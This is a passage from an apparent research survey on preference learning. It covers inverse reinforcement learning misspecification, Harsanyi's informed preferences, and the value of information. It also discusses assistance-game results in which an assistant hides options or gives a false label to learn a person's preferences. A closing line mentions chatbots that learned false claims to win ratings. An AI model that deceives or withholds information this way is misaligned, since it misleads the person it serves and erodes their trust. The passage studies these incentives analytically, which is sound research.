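Researchers can also hide information deliberately, then check whether a learner finds what is missing. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues did this in a mock kitchen in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021). Participants had two minutes to memorise a menu of three dishes, then made 25 dishes from memory, with a one-minute reminder after every five. Some recipes used salt and others sugar, but the researchers made the two indistinguishable.

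About 24% of the participants' actions were errors. Participants confused salt with sugar in 7% of their actions and made other mistakes, such as forgetting an ingredient, in 17%. The learner was given the recipes, the location of everything and which actions were errors. It had to infer which ingredients the person couldn't identify and how often they made mistakes for other reasons.

For each possible set of blind spots, the learner works out what the person could see, what they probably assumed about the rest, and what a competent cook would do given those assumptions. It adds a chance η of acting at random, then uses Bayes' rule to find the blind spots and η that best explain the record. The method can distinguish the two kinds of error because someone who can't tell salt from sugar keeps confusing those two, while random errors are spread over all the ingredients.

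The learner identified the exact pair of blind spots for about 30% of participants. Guessing would have succeeded about 0.2% of the time, because the learner considered every set of up to three of the 14 ingredients. It also correctly inferred that people tended to assume the salt was sugar. A version that fixed η at 1% did very badly, because it had to attribute ordinary carelessness to extra blind spots.

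The estimates of carelessness were less reliable. In a simulation with a colour-blind agent that acted at random 10% of the time, the learner usually recognised the colour blindness but estimated that the agent acted at random 40% of the time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that some records are explained about as well by a lot of noise and no blind spot as by a blind spot and little noise.

The experiment separates missing observations from everything else, including false beliefs about how the world works, which can also produce regular errors. A participant who misremembered one recipe as needing salt would make the same mistake every time that dish came up. Other dishes could distinguish this from a blind spot, because the participant would use salt and sugar correctly in them. To make that comparison, the learner would need a separate term for false beliefs about recipes, which it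 lacks.

### How much does a small error in the model matter?

No combination of these methods will produce a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. Theorists' answers seem to conflict.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors a learner can make and still draw the right conclusions. If the aim is only to find the best policies, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can tolerate a wide range of errors, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, that learner can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choice tolerates no error.

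Either kind of learner can reach wrong conclusions if it is mistaken about the person's discount factor or the dynamics that the person has in mind. That result counted conclusions as right only if they were exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expected small mistakes to give approximately right ones. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

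An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone can press a button or do nothing, which is worth 0. She thinks the button has a 50% chance of each of two outcomes, worth −99 and 101 to her, so pressing it seems to be worth 1. The bad outcome really has a 51% chance, so pressing is worth

0.51 × (−99) + 0.49 × 101 = −1

A learner assumes she knows the odds, which makes its model of her beliefs wrong by one percentage point. It infers from her choices that she values pressing the button at 1, so it presses the button for her, and on average she loses.

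If the two outcomes were worth 0 and 2, the same mistake would barely matter, because pressing would seem to be worth 1 but really be worth 0.98. In both cases, the error is 0.01 times the difference between the outcomes.

The more hopeful bound from Hong and colleagues has that difference built into it. It depends on the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. For someone with false beliefs about the dynamics, this divergence is at most

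2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

|A| is the number of actions, R_max is the maximum size of a reward, and Δ measures how far the beliefs in the model are from the person's. If R_max stays fixed, the divergence shrinks to zero along with Δ. If rewards can be arbitrarily large compared with the differences that show up in someone's choices, no Δ is small enough to be safe. The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore consistent about the button.

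The two papers also measure error differently. Suppose someone likes tea more than coffee by 0.01 and therefore picks it 50.25% of the time. A tiny error in the model could make the learner conclude the person likes coffee more by 0.01. Hong and colleagues would measure a squared error of 0.0004. On Skalse and Abate's scale, this is the largest possible error, because the learner has the ranking backwards.

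Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside and average over the datasets a person might produce, while Skalse and Abate consider the worst case among all the reward functions that fit. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often their smoothness condition holds. They also concede that ruling out some reward functions in advance might remove the worst cases, as long as the true one isn't ruled out.

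The hopeful bound can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, it limits the divergence to 8. A model that predicts a person will pick an option 12% of the time, when they actually pick it 88% of the time, has a divergence of only about 1.5. The bound shows that better models eventually help, but it doesn't show that a given model is good enough.

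Experiments give some reason to expect better results in practice. Hong and colleagues collected play from ten people in a version of Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A learner then had to infer the position of the landing pad. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers moved its model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This was a favourable test, since the learner had only one number to infer and its model of the player moved directly towards the correct one.

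A developer usually can't tell from a model's predictions how close it is to correct, because wrong values can make up for a wrong model, as in the boring task. In Hong and colleagues' theorem, closeness depends on the difference between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the person's true values. Suppose the person who always presses A wants the left dock and thinks the buttons are swapped. A learner that was given her goal but assumed she understood the buttons would predict B every time. The error shows up only when the researcher already knows the goal, as with a recipe or a marked landing pad.

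## Which preferences should a learner aim for once ignorance and error are removed?

In the Lunar Lander test, the researchers could tell that the players had made mistakes because they knew where the landing pad was. For most human judgements, we don't know the person's goal independently in this way. We could call the kitchen owner's approval a mistake only because we stipulated that she minds solvent. In a real case, anyone who calls a judgement mistaken needs another way to establish what the right one would have been.

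### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, proposed a standard that starts from the person's own preferences. He distinguished manifest preferences, which appear in behaviour, from true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

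Harsanyi's conditions about facts and reasoning correspond to missing sensors and faulty inference, respectively. An owner who can't see that clear solvent has dried on the counter lacks a fact, while one who sees a haze but mistakes it for a trick of the light has reasoned badly. If both dislike residue, both truly prefer a counter without it. Harsanyi's condition about state of mind fits neither account. He was thinking of strong emotions that hinder rational choice at the time, and temptation probably counts too.

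Harsanyi held that the only final test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. On his view, when we say that someone wants something bad for them, we mean that the want conflicts with their own deeper preferences. His later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medication A would work best, but Ron wrongly believes that B would, so he asks for B. His informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts.

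Harsanyi acknowledged that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. He also didn't think others should help satisfy all of them. When adding up what is good for society, he left out malice and envy, even in people who would keep those feelings after learning all the facts and thinking carefully. Knowing what someone values therefore doesn't settle what an assistant should do for them.

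### The argument for aiming at them

Applied to a learner, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People value outcomes themselves, and not only their beliefs about them.
2. Ignorance and faulty reasoning can make a person's judgement a poor guide to what they value.
3. Without ignorance and faulty reasoning, the person would make one definite judgement, and it would still be their own.
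4. The learner should therefore try to infer that judgement.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 3, which is easy to leave out. If careful, informed thought could lead a person to either of two judgements, or change them so much that the judgement is effectively someone else's, the learner has no single target.

Harsanyi supports premise 1 by pointing out that people don't want to live in a fool's paradise. They want actual success and actual love, even if an illusion would feel the same. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth makes a similar point with the example of an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank that world about the same as one without a genocide, even though he would prefer the one without. *The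 pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI relying only on such rankings would treat suffering as acceptable whenever people couldn't see it.

People also value pleasant experiences, some of which depend on false beliefs. For Harsanyi, how much these false-belief pleasures count depends on each person's informed preferences. He expects most people to give them less weight than pleasures based on the truth. Premise 1 is compatible with giving them some weight.

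*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* objects that Harsanyi's reasoning ultimately favours happiness over informed preferences. Suppose Bob wants Ann to be happy but wouldn't feel happier if she were. Adding up everyone's informed preferences counts Ann's happiness once for her and again for Bob. This is a problem for a theory that adds up people's preferences, but it doesn't threaten premise 1, because the objection assumes that Bob cares about something beyond his own feelings.

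Premise 2 is hard to dispute in cases like Ron's. Even critics of Harsanyi's kind of approach accept the premise in some settings. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe energy markets where competing suppliers sell identical products under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Nearly everyone would call this a mistake, because the offers can be ranked by final price, and that ranking doesn't depend on anyone's perceptions.

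### When careful reasoning doesn't pick a winner

Many choices have no such ranking. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that Infante and colleagues discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the choosers' median valuation was $3.12 and the sellers' was $7.12. No fact was hidden from either group. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

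A famous problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais shows what careful reasoning can and can't add. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Let nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth 1 and $2,500,000 be worth x. If these people maximise expected value, the first choice implies

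1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so x < 1.1

and the second implies

0.1x > 0.11, so x > 1.1

No value of x fits both. The statistician Leonard Savage made these choices himself, then tried to resolve the conflict by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets. In each problem, 89 of the tickets pay the same under either option, so only the other 11 matter. The choice is then between $500,000 for certain and 10 chances in 11 of winning $2,500,000. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said that he had corrected an error.

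Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's decision, but they doubt that it was the only correct one. He trusted his reaction to the new question more than his reaction to the old one. Someone who trusted the original second choice could have reversed the first instead and been just as consistent.

They make a related criticism of a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The method fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities, then replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones to infer what the patient "really" prefers. But people who answer Allais's questions know that the chance is 1%, and would say so if asked. They choose as if they had a false belief, without necessarily having one. A preference learner that corrects for a fitted belief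 model can make the same mistake.

Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioural economists implicitly assume an inner rational agent, with settled preferences, inside a shell of faulty psychology. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. They then give him perfect reasoning, complete self-control and every published fact. If Joe now works out that fruit is better overall, he will take the fruit. But his reasoning may not settle which is better, and then he makes no error by following his inclination, so his choice may still depend on the display.

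Hausman (2016) questions this criticism in *On the Econ within*. In his version of the example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to attribute a preference for fruit to Joe, without supposing that an inner agent has weighed everything up.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply that regret can depend on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might regret having to eat the fruit if he found he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which regret reflects his true self doesn't help, because his answer might also depend on where he was when asked.

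Each side is probably right about some people. If Joe regrets cake in every setting and never regrets fruit, a learner has good evidence of what he wants. If his regrets change with the setting, the learner may have nothing more to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in only one way, usually through more knowledge or reflection, and gaps that can be filled in several. Premise 3 holds only for the first kind of gap.

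This matters because most of the formal results assume that the person has a single true reward function, and the ambiguity Lang and colleagues describe is about which function that is. When Joe has no settled ranking of cake and fruit, even perfect knowledge of his beliefs wouldn't reveal one. Thoma (2024), in *Reply to Hausman*, argues that the mental states that best explain choices are often evaluations of particular aspects of the options, not total rankings. Joe could have stable views about health and about pleasure without a stable view of how to weigh them against each other.

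Infante and colleagues accept that economists may fit a consistent model to inconsistent choices if they need one for a decision. They call this regularisation and compare it to assigning a single address to someone who has two homes. A learner could do the same, as long as its designers didn't mistake the fitted preferences for ones the person already had.

### Would the informed judge still be the same person?

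Even if informed reflection led to one definite judgement, that judgement might no longer be the person's own. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised this objection in 1995 to theories that define a person's good as what they would want for themselves if fully informed. Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sets out two arguments from her paper.

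An informed self's advice may lack authority over the actual person. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to fully understand how this affects them. Her informed self would need that empathy and might then advise her to be kinder, but she may not care about the reasons for that advice. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of himself would order the chocolate pie.

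Rosati also argues that such an adviser may be impossible. Some choices are between lives that only certain kinds of people can fully appreciate, such as a life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity. An adviser who fully appreciated both would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments apply to full information, meaning everything there is to know about the options. A theory could instead be based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. This seems the better target for a learner, since telling the kitchen owner that a test strip is positive doesn't turn her into someone else. However, this weaker standard can't correct for ignorance of facts that a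 person is unable to take in, and a learner may have a great deal of such information.

Other replies defend the full-information theory or reject Rosati's starting point. Rosati argues that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can be among their motives. If the blunt friend already wishes she were kinder, the empathetic adviser's advice reflects a motive she already has.

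Sarch (2011) rejects Rosati's arguments for the view that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it. If things can be good for people who could never care about them, even fully informed preferences give a preference learner an incomplete guide to what is good for someone.

### A smoker who wishes to quit

Harsanyi's condition about state of mind raises a different difficulty. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think that an assistant shouldn't promote the habit, for instance by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They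 deny that refusing to promote it would impose someone else's values on him.

If Bob is in denial, we can ask what he would choose if he accepted the evidence. Harsanyi's example is harder because Jack, a heavy smoker, has no obvious false belief to correct. Jack has thought about smoking at length and decided that the pleasure isn't worth the risk, but he seldom resists the urge to smoke. In Harsanyi's story, Jack's desire to quit is stronger than his desire to smoke only in the sense that it is the one he would choose to satisfy, not in the sense that he feels it more intensely or usually acts on it.

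Harsanyi treats the desire that Jack would choose to satisfy as his real preference, and takes his decision to seek medical help as evidence that the desire is sincere. This is plausible, but no fact about cigarettes establishes it. Someone who thought that actions reveal priorities could accept every detail of the story and conclude that Jack prefers smoking. To call the smoking an error, we must first decide that his reflective judgement has more authority than his urges. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't infer this kind of normative assumption from behaviour.

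Harsanyi says that if addicts decide after careful thought that they are better off continuing to use drugs, we must accept that as their informed preference, so the assumption isn't a disguised disapproval of drugs. He expects most patients in severe pain to want their painkillers, but mentions that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

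Wentworth argues that people care mostly about latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer and never observe directly, such as whether someone else is happy. These variables may not correspond to anything in the AI's model, or in the world. This challenges even the assumption we have made so far that the learner and the person can agree on what the person's values are about.

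In the kitchen example, the owner might want the counter to be "clean". The learner's model contains the concentrations of several hundred compounds, none of which is exactly zero. A better sensor would measure them more precisely, and better reasoning would help the owner predict which ones will evaporate. Neither would reveal the concentration at which a counter stops being clean, because she has never needed a threshold. If she had to choose one, she might go by safety or by smell, which could give different thresholds.

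In other cases, a value may be about something that doesn't exist. Suppose someone tends a grave every week because they believe that it comforts the dead. If that belief is false, then once they knew all the facts, they might stop going, or they might continue as an act of remembrance. Harsanyi's procedure removes the false belief, but the original wish to comfort the dead doesn't determine what should replace it.

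Lang and Forré's feature beliefs face the same problem, because comparing them with true features assumes there is a fact about each feature. A covering model may not help, since several combinations of compounds might fit everything the owner has ever said about "clean", and there may be no combination that corresponds to the comfort of the dead.

Many ordinary values should translate well enough from the person's picture of the world into the learner's. In Wentworth's example of a genocide he hasn't noticed, he would know which world he preferred once he noticed it. Translation gets harder as the two pictures diverge, so it could be hardest where the learner knows most.

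### Are facts less contestable than corrections?

Harsanyi's later paper suggests why it often seems safer to supply facts than to correct someone's reasoning. He says a reasoned preference between two concerts depends partly on factual assumptions, such as how well each orchestra will play and whether friends will be there, and partly on how much these things matter to the listener. Supplying facts can correct the assumptions while leaving the listener to decide how much each thing matters. Correcting that weighing requires knowing the right weights, and the mug experiment shows how hard they can be to determine.

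However, correcting some errors of reasoning is just as safe. The mistake in line 7 of the proof is a mistake whatever the reader values. The owner who knows both test results and all the error rates but still puts the chance of residue at 10% has made an arithmetic mistake, and correcting it doesn't require any view about how much residue should bother her.

Supplying facts can be contestable too. Harsanyi's standard requires all the relevant facts, but relevance depends on what the person cares about, and nobody can consider everything at once, so someone has to select which facts to present. Infante and colleagues cite Kahneman's hypothesis that people give more weight to whatever they are currently attending to. A sign about sugar next to the cake might give Joe no new information and still change his choice by making him think about his health at that moment. Rosati argues that some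 facts can't be fully understood without new feelings, and Wentworth argues that some facts undermine the concepts in which the person's values were expressed.

It is therefore more useful to separate questions by whether their answers depend on the person's values. Whether there is solvent on the counter doesn't depend on them, and neither does whether line 7 follows from line 6. A learner can treat wrong answers to these questions as errors, whether they came from a missing observation or a faulty inference. How Joe should weigh his health against a slice of cake does depend on his values. If his answer changes with the display, the learner can't call either answer an error without adding a judgement of its own.

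## Should an assistant show the person more, or help with the reasoning?

An assistant that notices the kitchen owner is wrong about solvent on the counter could show her more evidence or help her interpret the evidence she has. If she reasons soundly and seeing more evidence takes no time, effort or money, it can't lower her expected payoff.

### A free test can't hurt a sound reasoner

Suppose the owner wants to roll out dough on the counter or on a board. Using the board is worth 0 to her. Using the counter is worth 20 if it is clean and −30 if it has residue, and she thinks the two are equally likely. A test gives the right result 80% of the time, whether or not the counter has residue.

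The table splits the expected value of each option by test result. For example, a clean counter with a negative result contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8, and a contaminated counter with a negative result contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × (−30) = −3, so the first entry is 5.

| Option | Test negative | Test positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Board | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, she has to pick one row, and the better total is 0. With the test, she can pick the better entry in each column, using the counter after a negative result and the board after a positive one, for a total of 5.

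The argument works for any numbers. Let f(j, k) be the entry for option j and test result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

A person who picks the best option for each result can't do worse than if she picked one option for all results, because she could still pick the same option every time. The two approaches are equal if one option is best whatever the result.

I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage and Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The theorem assumes that the evidence costs nothing and that the person updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best option. It also holds only on average, so evidence can still leave the person worse off in a particular case. A fifth of contaminated counters test negative, and the owner loses 30 each time she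 trusts one of those results.

### How a misread test does harm

Suppose the owner thinks a negative result means residue. She now uses the counter only after a positive result, which is worth −10 on average. Without the test she would have used the board and lost nothing.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows, in an example with the same payoffs, that smaller mistakes can also do harm. In kitchen terms, a favourable report should make the owner 56% sure that the counter is clean, but the counter is worth using only if she is at least 60% sure. If she overreacts and becomes 62.5% sure, she uses it and loses about 1.9 on average each time she gets such a report.

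She would probably want the report, because at 62.5% the counter seems to be worth 0.625 × 20 − 0.375 × 30 = 1.25. An assistant therefore can't tell whether information is harming someone by asking whether they want it.

Underreaction is safer, because someone who moves only part of the way towards the right belief never does worse on average with some information than with none. However, they can do worse with a detailed report than with a rough one. Suppose the owner always moves halfway from her starting point of 50%. If a rough report justifies 75% confidence, she reaches 62.5% and correctly uses the counter. A more detailed report might split those cases into some that justify 62.5% and others that justify 87.5%. In the 62.5% cases, she reaches only about 56% and uses the board, although the counter would have been better. In Whitmeyer's example, this lowers her average payoff from 5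 to about 4.6.

Whitmeyer considers all belief-updating rules that distort the correct belief in the same way regardless of what evidence produced it. Among these, only Bayes' rule guarantees that extra information never does harm and is useful for some decision. The theorem doesn't establish how often people face the decisions in which other rules do badly.

### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

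Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that one kind of extra information helped radiologists and another didn't. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays, and in some cases added the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

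Radiologists made better diagnoses when they had the clinical history. The AI's predictions made no difference on average, although they were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

According to the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose, for example, that a shadow should raise the probability of disease from 25% to 50%. A radiologist who counts the shadow once from her own reading and again through the AI's prediction reaches 75%. Double counting can make the predictions harmful, whereas Agarwal and colleagues show that too little weight alone would have left them helpful, which fits Whitmeyer's point about underreaction.

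The study leaves open whether the radiologists updated badly or updated soundly from a wrong idea of what the AI's predictions meant. The researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, so they didn't simply lack that fact. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, which is a practical reason to withhold accurate information from an expert.

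### An assistant with the same goal

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant may withhold information from a person even when it fully shares that person's goal.

In a partially observable assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward function, and each may see only part of the world. A pair of policies, one for each, is optimal if no other pair gives a higher expected reward. The assistant, unlike a naive learner, therefore aims at what the person values.

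An action is observation-interfering if the assistant has another action that affects the world and the immediate reward in the same way but gives the person strictly more information. One observation is strictly more informative than another if someone who has it could produce the other by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without looking at the world again, but not the reverse. For example, discarding error messages is observation-interfering because anyone with the full log could cross the errors out.

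If the assistant sees nothing that the person can't see, then in some optimal pair of policies the assistant never interferes with what the person observes. Emmons and colleagues also give an example in which the best assistant reveals its own failures. Logging is off, and the assistant's attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5, so the assistant turns logging on.

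The log is useful here because it changes her decision. Emmons described a less useful kind of display to Filan. A child carries a broom past the television so that his parents notice him cleaning, which is an example of overjustification.

### Hiding the versions that won't work

The assistant may have reason to interfere when it knows something the person doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions. She can see which versions are available, but only the assistant can see which will work with her other software. It can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list.

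The best assistant removes every incompatible version from the list. If four versions are available and only one works, a person who chooses optimally has a 25% chance of picking it from the full list and is certain to pick it from the filtered one.

The filtered list contains information that the full list lacks, so this case doesn't contradict Good's theorem. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer that the listed versions work. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as for single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in the policy sense. If she doesn't know about the filter, she still installs the right version, but she may wrongly believe that the others are unavailable.

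If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows without time or effort on either side, it no longer needs to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

### Offering a choice that isn't real

An assistant may also interfere to learn what someone wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics chip or an ordinary processor, and a little about which company made the processor. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and must later choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one for her.

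Today both computers are ordinary. If she picks her favourite, the assistant learns only which manufacturer she prefers. If it labels one of them as a graphics machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters later.

In the paper's example, getting the right processor today is worth 1 and getting the right type of machine later is worth 10. If the assistant starts at even odds about her preferences, honest labels are worth 1 + 5 = 6 on average. A false label is worth 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average, because she gets the right processor only half the time but the later choice is always correct.

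She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, for instance by picking the first computer if she prefers graphics machines. Optimal play would then need no false labels, but Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. Telling the assistant what she prefers would be more natural, and they prove that the incentive disappears if she and the assistant can send each other messages freely. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough, because she has the missing information. They set aside asking her before every decision because an assistant may have too many decisions to make.

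The false label is also the most troubling of the paper's examples. A filtered list can help someone who takes it at face value, but the person who sees the false label acts on a false statement and may get the wrong processor because of it. The calculation includes that loss, but not any loss of trust if she finds out.

### Leaving out how much better an option is

The remaining incentive comes from errors in choice. A person has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short help page identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives the difference in value.

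If she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, her average payoffs are

short page: 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93

full manual: ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) ≈ 3.86

After reading the short page, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time. If she reads in the manual that it is worth only 1, she picks it 73% of the time. If she reads that it is worth 7, her choice can't improve by much, because she was already likely to pick it.

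In Emmons and colleagues' calculation, the person understands the manual perfectly and is careless because the stakes look low. This differs from their explanation of the example, which is that a longer page is easier to misinterpret. Whether the result applies to real people depends on whether they make more mistakes when less is at stake. Capturing the effects of length or difficulty would require a different model.

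The result also reverses for someone who chooses more noisily. At β = 0.1, she gets about 2.39 with the short page and about 2.60 with the manual, because learning that the better setting is worth 7 now makes her noticeably more careful. Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently noisy Boltzmann chooser never does worse with the extra information, so modeling someone as highly irrational isn't by itself a reason to simplify what they see.

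The table shows which remedies remove each incentive for observation-interfering actions.

| Why the assistant interferes | Free communication | Optimal play by the person |
|---|---|---|
| It knows something she doesn't | Removes it, if the assistant can tell her | Doesn't remove it |
| It wants to learn her preferences | Removes it, if both can send messages | Removes it, but may need an implausible code |
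| She makes Boltzmann errors | No obvious help, as neither has anything private to tell | Removes it |

### How much should the assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to see how these incentives trade off. A product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide up to four products before she chooses, and does best by hiding those with the lowest numbers, counting any number it can't see as 0.5. She then picks a visible product by the Boltzmann rule, using only the numbers she sees. The researchers ran 30,000 trials, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

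When the person's choices were very noisy (β = 0.01) and the assistant knew two numbers, it did best by hiding four products, which effectively made the choice for her. As her choices became less noisy, hiding products destroyed more useful information. An assistant with no private information always did worse when it hid more products. Having more private information gave the assistant reason to hide more, up to a point.

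We can calculate the average payoffs exactly for two extreme cases: a person who always picks the highest number she can see, and a person who picks at random.

| Products hidden | Careful person, assistant knows 0 numbers | Careful person, assistant knows 2 | Careful person, assistant knows 5 | Random person, assistant knows 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
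| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

Hiding products raises the careful person's average by at most about 0.08. If an assistant that knew all five numbers could tell her them, she would average about 1.48, more than it can achieve by hiding products. The experiment had no human participants, so it shows how the incentives work in one model, not how much an assistant should hide from real people.

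### Acting on the wrong diagnosis

In these games, the assistant knows how the person makes decisions. A real assistant has to infer this, and if it infers wrongly, it may withhold useful information or supply more information that the person can't use.

Take the test that is right 80% of the time. It gains the owner 5 on average if she reads it correctly and loses her 10 if she reads it backwards. If the assistant thinks there is a probability p that she reads it backwards, offering her the test is worth

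5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

It should therefore stop offering the test once p exceeds one third.

Suppose p starts at 20%. The assistant later finds residue on a counter she used, but doesn't know what her test showed. If she reads tests correctly, she uses 20% of contaminated counters, because the test misses those. If she reads them backwards, she uses 80%. Bayes' rule gives

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

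The assistant now withholds the test, although the test may have been wrong. It also no longer sees how she responds to results, which is the evidence that could correct its diagnosis. If she was reading the tests correctly, she loses 5 on average each time.

Now suppose she does read tests backwards, but the assistant thinks her only problem is a poor sensor. It gives her a better test, which is right 95% of the time. Her average falls from −10 to −13.75, because she now reaches the wrong conclusion more often. If she had been ignoring the tests, the better one would have made no difference.

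Here the assistant would do better to print the meaning of each colour on the strip than to simply show or withhold the result. A competent reader would do no worse with the labels, and they could raise the average of someone who reads the strip backwards from −10 to 5. They would correct what she thinks the colours mean without changing her values.

Explanations are riskier when the assistant may be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Participants could search the web, and some also saw output from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

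People who worked without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. The gain came mainly from sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and the quotations did no detectable harm on the others. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged. Overall, the fuller help gave no significant improvement.

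This is some support, though not strong support, for showing evidence and leaving the verdict to the person. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the baseline, and only this one gave a significant overall gain (p = 0.023). The gain also disappeared in a later round, when people had more practice, and by then seeing the verdicts, reasoning and confidence scores made them less accurate. The right kind of help can therefore change as a person learns. The fact-checker also did some of the searching and selecting for people, who could have found the same pages themselves, so the quotations weren't purely a better sensor.

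Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere with what someone sees and let the person override it. This would give the person a chance to notice a wrong diagnosis, though it wouldn't prevent one.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A developer can avoid some of this diagnosis by changing when people give feedback. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice right after the conversation has to predict how well the advice will work, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbots learned to make false claims, propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen an outcome.

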